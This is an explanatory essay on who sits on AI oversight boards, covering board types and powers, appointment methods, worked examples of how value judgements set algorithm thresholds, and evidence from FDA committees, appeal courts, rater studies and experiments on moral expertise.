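# Who should sit on AI oversight boards? Expertise, interests and the representation of affected people

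## What is an AI oversight board, and how do its members' views reach an algorithm?

An AI oversight board is a standing group appointed by a company, government or international body to advise on AI systems, review them or constrain their use. The names of these boards vary (ethics board, advisory council, scientific panel, trust, review committee), and so do their powers. Some meet a few times a year and write non-binding recommendations. Others make rules with legal force or choose a company's directors. In each case, a small group influences systems that affect far more people than the board could include, and the members' own judgements about what is fair or harmful can be built into the software.

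### The main kinds

Technology companies' ethics boards advise managers on products and research, usually in private. Microsoft's Aether Committee, set up to advise the company's leadership on AI, had 20 members when *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) compared the sizes of such bodies. Some boards are short-lived, such as the external council that Google announced in 2019 and closed a week later.

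A few companies have gone further and given an outside body legal powers. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees hold a special class of the company's shares. The shares have no economic value. They give the trust the right to elect a growing number of the seven directors, and eventually a majority (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The trust's appointees are now a majority, which Anthropic announced when the trust put Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on the board. In October 2026 the trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a Washington security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist, with one seat vacant.

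Governments mostly appoint advisory committees. In March 2026 President Trump named the first 13 members of his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The council can have up to 24 members, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026), and it advises and recommends. It exists by executive order, so each president forms a new one. Congress also created an advisory committee by statute, and the Secretary of Commerce appoints its members, according to GovInfo's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*. Expert panels with a legal mandate are similar to these committees. The European Commission announced a 60-member scientific panel for the EU's AI Act in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and the United Nations also has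 a panel.

A regulator's governing board is different because it runs an agency that makes and enforces rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency has a five-member board. The *California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2022), as reproduced by Justia, gives the agency "full administrative power, authority, and jurisdiction" to carry out the state's privacy law. The board has used that power to write rules for software that makes decisions about people, and businesses must comply with them from 1 January 2027, according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

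Some review committees are local. West Midlands Police, in England, set up a laboratory to analyse police data. Under the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Terms of Reference as at 1 April 2019* (2019), a committee advises whether each of the lab's projects should go ahead or change. In San Diego, the nine volunteers on the Privacy Advisory Board review the surveillance technology that city departments use.

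### Advisory and binding powers

An advisory board can only make recommendations, while a board with binding powers can make decisions that the organisation must carry out. Most of the bodies above are advisory, including the president's council, both local committees and nearly all company ethics boards. California's board and Meta's Oversight Board have binding powers. Meta's board can overrule the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. In April 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of no other company ethics board with binding powers.

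In practice, the line between binding and advisory power is less clear. Anthropic's trustees have binding power only over the choice of directors. They advise on the risks of AI and other major decisions. A trustee who thought a new model too dangerous to release could not order the company to hold it back, and would need the directors to agree. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters under the terms of the company's November 2026 share offering. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board with only contractual rights also cannot force a company to obey, and that the worst the company faces is liability for breach of contract.

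Advisers have some informal leverage, because they can publish their advice or resign in a way that embarrasses the company. If a board has no legal power and its members are unwilling to quarrel with the company in public, it may mainly benefit the company's reputation. Critics call this "ethics washing", which means using the appearance of ethical review to avoid real constraint. Even a board with legal power can be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the organisations it oversees.

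### How members get their seats

The simplest arrangement is for the organisation under review to pick its own reviewers. Axon, which makes Tasers and police cameras, did so for the first members of its policing ethics board. But a company can choose people who are unlikely to object, and Schuett and colleagues argue that a board is more independent if it appoints later members itself. Anthropic's trust roughly follows that model, since the company says existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with" it. This reduces the company's control, though a group that chooses its own successors may keep choosing people like its current members.

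Governments name the members of most public bodies, and they can divide the appointments among several officials. In California the governor appoints the chair and one other member, while the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly appoint one each, so no single official picks a majority. Another method is an open call, in which anyone with the right qualifications can apply and the appointing body must meet quotas that keep the membership balanced. The EU's scientific panel, for example, can have at most three experts per country (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*).

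Some boards reserve seats for particular professions or groups. San Diego's privacy board must include an auditor or accountant, a computer security professional and a lawyer or organisation with expertise in privacy or civil rights. At least four of its nine members must come from "equity-focused" organisations, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council creates privacy board to oversee surveillance technologies* (2022). The city's ordinance also requires every member to have a demonstrated interest in privacy rights, which is reasonable for a privacy board but partly determines what its members will care about.

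Discussions of reserved seats often refer to "stakeholders". A stakeholder is any person or organisation with something to gain or lose from a decision, including the companies that profit from it, so a board made up entirely of software vendors would still be a board of stakeholders. Affected people are those whose lives an AI system changes, whether or not they use it or chose it.

Finally, an organiser can choose members by lot, usually with quotas so that the group resembles the population. This is called sortition, and none of the boards described so far uses it.

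An official who appoints a board's members can also leave its seats empty. San Diego's mayor appoints all nine members of the city's surveillance oversight board, subject to the council's approval. By July 2024, so many seats were vacant that the board could not reach a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to hold a meeting. KPBS reported in *San Diego's surveillance watchdog hobbled as mayor leaves vacancies unfilled* (2024) that a former member accused the mayor's administration of deliberately delaying appointments to stifle oversight.

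In an early paper on the problem, Schuett and colleagues set out five choices in designing a board: its membership, responsibilities, legal structure, decision-making process (including whether decisions are binding) and resources. On membership, they tell companies to consider expertise, diversity, seniority and how the public sees a candidate. They suggest that seniority matters most on advisory boards, because directors and managers may take senior people more seriously. The paper gives options and reasons for them but does not test which ones work, and it covers only companies and reducing risk. Schuett and colleagues also briefly raise a harder problem, that somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and ask, "How fair is fair enough?" A board that answers this question for a working system is choosing a number, even if its members don't think of it that way.

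### How a value judgement becomes a setting

In an invented example, a benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 300 contain errors. A program scores each claim by how likely it is to be wrong, and the office investigates every claim that scores above a cut-off. The cut-off is a setting that somebody types in. The two candidates are a strict setting with a low cut-off and a lenient one with a high cut-off.

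| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 900 | 300 |
| Errors found | 240 | 150 |
| Errors missed | 60 | 150 |
| People wrongly flagged | 660 | 150 |

The strict setting finds 90 more errors but puts 510 more people with correct claims under investigation, or about 5.7 people for each additional error found. It is therefore better only if finding one more error is worth wrongly investigating that many people.

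To see the whole range of answers, let *w* be the number of wrongful investigations that a board would accept in order to find one more error. The net value of a setting is then *w* times the errors found, minus the people wrongly flagged: 240*w* − 660 for the strict setting and 150*w* − 150 for the lenient one. If *w* is below 1, both come out negative and the office should switch the program off. Between 1 and 5.7 the lenient setting wins, and above 5.7 the strict one does. (The sum leaves out investigators' wages, which would push the thresholds up.)

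The strict setting leads to 5.7 more wrongful investigations than the lenient one for each additional error it finds. The lenient setting therefore fits the values of a board member who would accept up to four wrongful investigations per error. That member might still approve the strict setting if they saw only its average, which is 2.75 wrongful investigations per error found.

Accuracy is not a neutral way to choose between the settings either, because it counts every mistake equally, which is the same as setting *w* at 1. The strict setting handles 9,280 claims correctly and the lenient one 9,700, but a program that flags nobody, and so misses all 300 errors, also scores 9,700.

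To inform the choice of *w*, the office can measure how much money the average error involves, how long an investigation takes and how many claimants go without income in the meantime. But data can't settle how many blameless people it is right to investigate to find one more error. A retired auditor and someone who once lost a month's benefits to a mistaken inquiry could read the same figures correctly and still give very different answers. The choice of *w* controls how the system behaves, and if a board doesn't make it, it falls to an engineer who keeps the default cut-off or a manager who has enough staff for 300 investigations but not 900.

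### Agenda, definitions, evidence and wording

Few boards can set a cut-off directly. Their members more often influence it indirectly, and only if the matter comes before them. San Diego's board exists to review surveillance technology, but nobody told it about the police department's contract for a product called Flock Nova. After the contract came to light, the board's chair, Tim Blood, began pressing the mayor and the city attorney for a formal process that would involve the board, according to Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026). Meeting rules can also keep a matter from reaching a board. Schuett and colleagues note that a board that can meet only when the company asks it to cannot respond properly to an emergency.

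A rule's definitions determine which systems it covers. According to the National Law Review, California's privacy agency proposed in 2023 to cover any system that facilitated human decisions "in whole or in part". A later draft, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, covered technology that replaced human decisions or would "substantially facilitate" them, meaning that its output was a key factor. The final version, quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, covers only technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. If a lender's software scores applicants and a clerk decides after seeing the score, the 2023 wording covers the software. The second wording covers it if the score is a key factor, and the final wording excludes it as long as the clerk actually makes the decision.

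Agency staff estimated that the changes the board approved in spring 2025 would exempt 90% of the businesses the rules had first covered and cut first-year compliance costs from $834 million to $143 million, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California regulator weakens AI rules* (2025). Those figures cover all the changes, including the removal of behavioural advertising from the rules, so the new definition accounts for only some of the drop. Consumer groups worried that the agency was deferring too much to business, which is close to an accusation of capture. It is hard to say how far the members' own views drove the result, because Vinhcent Le, the board member who had led the drafting, had recently left, and Governor Gavin Newsom, whose office fills two of the five seats, had written to the agency in support of a rollback.

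Members also choose which evidence to believe, usually from what other people have sent them. Ashkan Soltani, then the agency's executive director, said that businesses and their representatives had supplied 90% of the comments on the draft before the agency held listening sessions around the state. Members also had to judge the agency's own estimates. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the agency put the cost of the final rules at $4.8 billion over ten years and the benefits at $282 billion, mostly because it expected cybersecurity audits and risk assessments to reduce crime. The industry group TechNet was among those who thought the benefits were overstated. A member who accepts the crime estimate will find almost any version of the rules worth its cost, but one who doubts it has to decide how much businesses should spend on compliance to protect privacy, a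 problem similar to the one the benefits office faced.

Board members' views also reach an algorithm through the wording of standards. Under California's final rules, a human reviewer counts as involved only if that person knows how to interpret the software's output, considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Without the last condition, a clerk who had to approve whatever the software produced would count as involved. The board was less strict on risk assessments. At the meeting where it voted unanimously for the weaker draft, board member Brandie Nonnecke warned that if the agency relied on industry to show what an assessment looks like, companies could end up "writing the exam by which they're graded".

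## Does it matter who sits on the board?

People who argue over seats on AI oversight boards assume that different members would make different decisions. There is little direct evidence of this for AI boards. A good test needs a long run of similar decisions by groups whose membership changes, and most AI boards are new, meet in private and don't publish individual votes. Better evidence comes from American drug committees and appeal courts, which do keep such records, and from experiments in which researchers changed the people whose judgements were used to train an algorithm. This evidence suggests that membership matters, but mainly in close or divisive cases and on fewer subjects than the arguments over seats imply.

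### Financial ties and votes on drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes advice from more than 30 committees of outside experts, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). Like most AI boards, these committees can only make recommendations. But they publish transcripts that show how members voted, which most AI boards don't do, and members have to report their financial ties to drug companies. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared those ties with 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

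Members whose only ties were to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, had odds of voting in its favour 1.49 times those of members without ties. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting in favour, a member with ties only to the sponsor would have a 60% chance. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the odds ratio was 4.97, which would raise the chance from 50% to 83%. For members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors, the ratio was 1.16, too close to 1 to distinguish from chance.

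The kind of tie mattered too. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2014) found that members who owned part of the sponsor or gave paid talks for it alone tended to vote more favourably, while those who took honoraria from both the sponsor and its rivals tended to vote less favourably. One possible reason is that an expert who works for several rivals has little to gain from favouring any of them. That reasoning may not apply to an AI board that writes rules for a whole industry, because a weak rule could benefit every company a member has ties to.

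These figures can't show that money changed anyone's mind, since companies may hire experts who already think well of their products. But a person with ties only to the sponsor is more likely to vote in its favor either way, so the reason matters less when choosing board members.

A biased vote also doesn't always change a committee's recommendation. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, a Journal of the American Medical Association study of FDA meetings from 2001 to 2004, recounted the votes without the members who had conflicts of interest. Excluding everyone with any conflict made the result less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, typically by three votes, and more favourable at eight. It didn't turn a favourable result into an unfavourable one, or the reverse, at any meeting. Conflicted members were usually too few to reverse a result, making up about 13% of the committee at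 the median meeting in Pham-Kanter's data.

Self-interest also does not easily explain the individual votes in the earlier study. Members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely than unconflicted colleagues to support the drug under review, although their interests should have led them to oppose it. Ties to the sponsor had no clear effect, but only 11 meetings were usable for that comparison.

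Yet conflicted votes can be decisive. In 2005, just after the period of the recount, the committee met to review the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% among the other members. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

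*Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes another null result, from the law scholars Joseph Golek and James Cooper. Committees with conflicted members recommended approval 70.0% of the time, and committees without them 69.1%. Where the conflicts favoured the drug, the rate was 80%, but the FDA approved 90% of the drugs in that group. Gaffney points out that Golek and Cooper did not check whether the committees and the agency had approved the same drugs. Golek and Cooper also found that votes by conflicted committees rarely surprised the stock market. This is weak evidence of fairness, because investors who knew that a committee was friendly to a company would have expected it to approve the drug.

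### A woman on a panel of judges

Members bring financial ties with them, but a committee could also change because one member influences the others. US appeal courts offer a way to test this influence, because three judges hear each case and the courts assign them to panels more or less at random. *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging* (Boyd, Epstein and Martin, 2010) compared the votes of male judges who sat with at least one woman to those of similar male judges who sat only with men, across 13 areas of law.

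In cases about sex discrimination at work, a male judge was 12 to 14 percentage points more likely to vote for the plaintiff if a woman was on the panel. For a man of average political views, that was a relative increase of almost 85%. Even the most liberal men had no more than a 20% chance of voting for the plaintiff on all-male panels, while even the most conservative men had at least a 20% chance on mixed panels. Female judges were about 10 percentage points more likely than comparable men to vote for the plaintiff.

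In the other 12 areas, which included abortion, affirmative action and sexual harassment, there was no reliable difference between men and women or between mixed and all-male panels. Boyd and colleagues counted more than 30 earlier statistical studies of sex and judging. About a third found clear effects, a third had mixed results and a third found none.

Boyd and colleagues think information best explains this pattern. Women who had built careers in a male-dominated profession knew things about discrimination at work that their male colleagues did not, and the men found that knowledge credible. If female judges had been representing women in general, they should also have voted differently from men on abortion and harassment, and the men would have had no particular reason to follow them. Another possibility, which the data could not rule out, is that the men changed their votes to keep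 good relations with a colleague.

If the information account is right and applies to AI boards, a member's background will change colleagues' votes only on subjects where it gives the member knowledge that those colleagues lack. Someone who once lost benefits because of a mistaken fraud inquiry might influence a board's decision about fraud-detection software but not its decision about facial recognition.

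The judges are evidence against the common worry that a group's only member on a board will be outvoted and ignored. Panels with two women were rare, so the effect came almost entirely from lone women. But a lone woman was one of three judges on her panel, while FDA committees typically have about 13 voters, of whom only one, on average, is a patient representative. If every other member independently has a 70% chance of voting yes, the other two members of a three-person panel split evenly 42% of the time, leaving the lone member to decide the case. On a committee of 13, the other 12 split evenly only 8% of the time.

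The lone member of a large board therefore depends mostly on persuasion, and it is unclear how well that works. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 FDA meetings but did not test whether patient and consumer representatives changed any votes. They note that at least 60% of committee votes are not unanimous, so one vote could sometimes be decisive. They also found that 38% of the meetings included a patient or consumer representative active in an advocacy group that received drug company funding, so a seat for patients doesn't guarantee a representative independent of industry.

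### Choosing a jury for an algorithm

Researchers can't easily swap the members of a working board, but they can swap the people whose ratings train software and see how its output changes. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) did this with software that detects toxic comments on social media. They used 107,620 comments, each rated by five people. Pairs of raters disagreed about 36% of the time on whether a comment was toxic. An ordinary classifier hides such disagreements by learning a single combined answer.

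Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how each individual rater would judge a new comment. A user could then choose the mix of gender, race and political affiliation for a jury of 12. The software drew matching raters from the data, predicted their ratings and averaged them. It repeated the draw 100 times so that one unusual jury could not determine the result.

Sixteen people who moderate communities on Reddit or Discord designed juries. On average, the juries' share of non-White members was 2.9 times that of the original pool of raters. The juries changed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions, and the changes were concentrated on divisive comments. Raters disagreed 46% of the time about the comments whose classification changed, compared with 37% for the rest.

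The 13.6% probably overstates how much the choice of jurors mattered. Even with the same mix of raters, the jury model predicted a group's verdict more accurately than the standard classifier, so some decisions may have changed because the model was better. On the other hand, simulated jurors can't persuade one another as the judges seem to have done.

The experiment also showed that a person's demographic group reveals little about their ratings. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the standard classifier missed an individual's rating by 0.90 on average. A model given only the rater's groups missed by 0.81, and one also given the rater's identity missed by 0.61. Group membership therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in language models trained on five rating tasks. The models learned how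 individual raters tended to rate, but little about how ratings relate to demographics. If a board reserves a seat for a woman or a conservative, which woman or conservative it chooses may therefore matter more than the group they represent.

More recent work concerns the language models behind chatbots, which companies train partly on people's ratings of their answers. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. They trained versions of seven fairly small models on the ratings of different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives',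 and there was a similar gap between models trained on White and Black people's ratings.

The method of combining the ratings had a larger effect. Keeping every rating, including conflicting ones, reduced toxicity by about 24 points compared with no training. Taking the majority view reduced it by 16 points, and using only the cases in which all raters agreed reduced it by 4. A board's voting rule could matter in a similar way, since a majority vote discards whatever the losing side knew. However, another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but all these results depend on its standard of toxicity.

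*BA-DPO* (2026) offers further evidence that raters' biases reach the finished model. In its experiments, direct preference optimisation, a common training method that Ali and colleagues also used, passed on the bias in every model and setting.

Other recent results are weaker or null. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, asked 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models in conversation. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. But when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, people called it a tie 65% of the time, perhaps because they picked their own topics and few conversations raised an ethical problem. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and has an interest in showing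 that the choice of participants matters.

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose between two actions in a series of scenarios, and their tendency to favour particular traits was consistent across every demographic group recorded. Even one person's ratings may be inconsistent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that some of the variation in ratings comes from changes in a person's state during the work, and no choice of board members would remove that variation.

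### Are wider boards more likely to be right?

The evidence discussed so far is about whether members change decisions, not whether a wider membership improves them. Two mathematical arguments suggest that it does. The older is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 and which concerns majority votes between two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that it assumes voters are competent, meaning that each is right more than half the time, and independent, meaning that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely.

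If five board members are each independently right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time, which is better than any member alone. That figure is the sum of the chances that exactly three members are right (34.6%), exactly four are (25.9%) and all five are (7.8%). With 11 such members, the majority is right 75% of the time. But if each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right just 32% of the time, which is worse than one member alone.

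The gain shrinks when members think alike:

| Five members, each right 60% of the time | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| All vote independently | 68% |
| Two always vote the same way | 65% |
| Three or more always vote the same way | 60% |

On a five-member board, three members who always agree decide every vote. Replacing one of them with an equally accurate but independent person raises the board's accuracy from 60% to 65%. Even a newcomer who was right only half the time would raise it to 62%, because the other independent members could then affect the result. This is an argument for variety on a board, even when the newcomer is no wiser than anyone else.

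Jury theorems apply poorly to real boards, whose members seldom judge independently. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that independence and competence are in fundamental tension. Members become competent partly by reading the same evidence and listening to the same specialists, which also leads them into the same mistakes. Businesses and their representatives at first supplied 90% of the comments on California's draft privacy rules, so five board members from very different backgrounds could still have been misled by the same missing information.

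The newer argument comes from the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, who summarised their theorem as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, people search for the best solution to a problem, and each person has a fixed way of improving on the current solution. Suppose there are four solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Ann can get from the first or second to the fourth, but is stuck at the third. Bob can get from the third to the fourth, but is stuck at the first and second. If the starting point is random, Ann alone averages 3.75 points and Bob 2.75. Two people who think exactly like Ann still average 3.75, while Ann and Bob together always reach 4.

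The general theorem similarly assumes that nobody makes a solution worse, that nobody always finds the best one, and that somebody in the available pool can improve on any solution short of the best. A large enough random group will then include everyone it needs to reach the best solution. Hong and Page draw the group of top performers from a very large pool, so it ends up as copies of the single best person and gets stuck where that person does.

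The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, calls the arguments "fundamentally flawed" and an example of the misuse of mathematics. Her examples show how simple the theorem is. A later critique, *Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Framework* (2023), proves elementary versions of it without probability and derives a version in which ability trumps diversity. The critics are right that the theorem can't show that a diverse board will outperform an expert one, because real experts are not copies of one another and a real board has no guarantee that someone on it can always see the next improvement. The modest lesson that remains, from Ann and Bob, is that a second person with the same skills and blind spots adds little.

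### Choices without an agreed right answer

Both arguments also depend on there being a correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann say the main metaphysical assumption of jury theorems is that one option is objectively right or better. Hong and Page's argument likewise requires everyone to rank the solutions in the same order, because otherwise one person's improvement might seem worse to another.

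Some of the questions a board considers have right answers, as the theorem requires. Whether a program flags 900 claims or 300 is a matter of fact, and so is whether new audits will prevent as much crime as an agency predicts, even if nobody can know for years. On such questions, a board has good reason to want members with different sources of information. But people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how many blameless claimants it is acceptable to investigate to find one more error. Unless that question also has a right answer, no member can be right about it 60% of the time, and the theorem does not apply.

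Membership can matter even more in such cases. In the benefits office described earlier, the choice between the strict and lenient settings depended on whether a person would accept more than about 5.7 wrongful investigations per extra error found. Suppose that the most five board members would accept is 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 respectively. They choose the lenient setting by three votes to two. If someone with a limit of 5 replaces the member with a limit of 2, the board still chooses the lenient setting. If the new member's limit is 8, the board switches to the strict setting, and the office investigates 510 more people with correct claims. The original members and the new one could all have read the figures correctly, and neither theorem gives a reason to prefer one replacement to the other.

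## Are there experts on right and wrong?

The usual case for appointing ethicists is that board members can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do, so it would help to have someone who is better at moral questions. This case rests on three claims: some people reason better about morality than others, those who appoint the board can identify them, and their judgement should therefore carry more weight. Someone could accept that moral experts exist and still deny that a board should defer to them.

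### The case for moral experts

The best-known defence of moral expertise is the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 article "Moral Experts". Many philosophers at the time thought their job was to analyse moral language and that they had no special claim to know what anyone should do. Singer (2024) returned to the article in a lecture on the "startling change in moral philosophy" since then.

Singer argues that to reach a sound moral decision, people need to collect the relevant facts, work out how those facts bear on their moral views, check their reasoning for mistakes and notice where self-interest has distorted it. Moral philosophers have practice at spotting bad arguments, know the concepts involved and are paid to work full time on such problems. He therefore expects them to do better, on average, than people with neither the training nor the time.

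Singer also answered two objections. One was that moral judgements only express feelings, so nobody's are better than anyone else's. Singer replied that few philosophers hold so crude a view. The other came from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who argued that knowing right from wrong is largely a matter of caring about it, so nobody can be an expert in it. But people can care a great deal about doing right without knowing what is right. Everyone on the benefits office's board might care about claimants and still be unsure whether to choose the strict or the lenient setting.

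Most philosophers side with Singer, though they are hardly neutral on the question. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe moral expertise exists and think philosophical training helps people acquire it, but they disagree about what it consists of.

Even if there are experts on right and wrong, somebody has to identify them. An ethicist has no track record that can be checked the way a forecaster's can be checked against the weather. A doctorate is evidence of skill in argument, but skilled philosophers still reach opposite conclusions. A minister or company choosing among several equally qualified ethicists can pick the one whose published views are most convenient.

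### Testing philosophers' judgement

Part of Singer's claim is testable. Researchers can check whether people's answers to a moral problem change for reasons that should make no difference, such as the order of the questions, without knowing the right answer. Early experiments of this kind almost always tested people without philosophical training. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, some philosophers therefore argued that the results were not evidence about experts, a reply known as the "expertise defense".

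In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested professional philosophers and found that the order of the questions affected them about as much as it affected two comparison groups. Their 2015 study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave philosophers a better chance to resist this effect. The study recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, including 104 professors who specialised in ethics, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

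All participants judged two versions of the trolley problem. In one, flipping a switch diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a track where it kills one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. Of the people who judged the switch first, 24% gave the two actions the same moral rating, compared with 45% of those who judged the push first.

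The ethics specialists were no more consistent than the other philosophers. The share of specialists who rated the two actions equally went from 26% to 56% depending on the order of the cases, compared with 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. The specialists' results include a variant with a trapdoor instead of a push. The specialists were a small group, so the difference between the two groups could be chance.

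The participants also chose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 800 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and would otherwise save nobody, so both would save 200 on average. Some participants were told how many people would be saved and others how many would die. The table combines the results with those of a similar problem about a nuclear accident.

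| Chose the gamble | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% |

Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These people took roughly twice as long as the others, but order and wording influenced them just as much. Being familiar with the problems or having a stable opinion about them beforehand didn't reduce these effects either.

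One defence of the philosophers is that the wording carried real information, since "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this because the wording should then have had the same effect on the second problem each person saw, but answers to that one were closer to an even split.

The experiment is a limited guide to boards because participants answered artificial puzzles in a minute or two, while a board can take weeks and its members can correct one another. It also tested reactions to cases more than skill in argument. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier research in which philosophers were better than other people at avoiding tempting wrong answers to maths problems, and philosophy graduate students were better at evaluating arguments. An ethicist may well be worth having for that skill, but their first reaction to a case deserves no special trust.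 "Finds 240 of the 300 errors" and "misses 60 of the 300 errors" describe the same setting in the benefits office, and an ethicist who reads only one of them is probably as easily swayed by the wording as anyone else. Staff who write papers for a board should include both.

### Should experts' judgement carry more weight?

The philosopher David Archard replied to the defenders of moral expertise in a 2011 article, "Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts". Archard argues that philosophers have no superior source of moral knowledge, because moral theories ultimately depend on judgements that everybody can make. Philosophers test a theory against common-sense morality, the basic rules that ordinary people already know and live by, and would discard a theory that implied that torturing someone for fun was acceptable. Archard rejects two other grounds for scepticism, that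 philosophers disagree and that the experts among them are difficult to identify. The article adds that even if philosophers had some limited expertise, the values of autonomy and democracy would count against other people deferring to it.

Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard*, rejects the argument from common sense. The argument has an obvious weakness, which is that people who share a starting point aren't all equally good at seeing what follows from it. The rules of grammar also depend on how ordinary people speak, but a linguist can still work out things about those rules that most speakers have never noticed.

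The point about democracy is harder to answer. A doctor usually advises patients on how to get something they already want, but an ethicist who decides how many blameless people an office may investigate is choosing the aim for people who might reject it. *How moral philosophers can help society* (Mintz-Woo, 2025) describes a more modest role, in which philosophers help people make better-informed choices and accept that those people will weigh the costs and benefits of each position differently. An ethicist in that role would explain to the rest of the board what each option commits them to, and then have one vote like everyone else.

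### Technical experts make value judgements too

A board can't avoid these disputes by appointing engineers and keeping to technical questions. This follows from the argument from inductive risk in the philosophy of science. Evidence is never complete, so anyone who declares a claim established might be wrong. How much evidence they should demand depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

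Suppose an engineer has to report whether a self-driving car is safer than a human driver, and the probability that it is safer is *p*. If the engineer wrongly calls it safer, people die in crashes that a human would have avoided, a harm of size *A*. If the engineer wrongly says it isn't, people die in crashes that the car would have avoided, a harm of size *B*. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *A* for calling the car safer and *p* × *B* for saying it isn't. The engineer should therefore call it safer only if *p* is above *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*).

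If wrongly approving the car is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, an engineer should approve it when it is more than 50% likely to be safe. If wrongly approving it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. Two engineers who both think the car is 80% likely to be safe could therefore write opposite reports without either making a technical error, because they disagree about how bad each mistake is.

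It is good practice for the engineer to report the 80% and let somebody else decide, but this hands over only the last decision. To arrive at 80%, the engineer had to decide whether to count near misses, whether to discard a test with a faulty sensor and how much driving in the rain was enough. Each choice makes one kind of mistake more likely and the other less likely, and there are far too many such choices to send to a board.

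A board therefore has reason to ask what kind of expert it is getting. In the benefits office, a statistician can judge whether the test claims resemble real ones closely enough to trust the estimate that the strict setting would wrongly flag 660 people. Someone skilled in moral argument can point out that even picking the most accurate setting is a value judgement. A person who has been investigated may know things about the effects that the other two don't. Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014), in *Rethinking Moral Expertise*, base their account of expertise on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and can't fully put into words. Their account therefore allows for expertise gained through experience of the system. One member might have all three kinds of expertise, but a philosopher can't replace a statistician just because both are called experts.

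### Germany's rule for unavoidable crashes

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission to write ethical guidelines for self-driving cars. Among other things, it had to consider what a car should do when it can't avoid hitting someone but can affect whom it hits. A former constitutional judge chaired the 14-member Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). The other members included several more lawyers, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, a Catholic bishop and the heads of Germany's automobile club and consumer federation. Most of the expertise was in law and technology, and the only member listed as holding a chair in ethics held it in business ethics.

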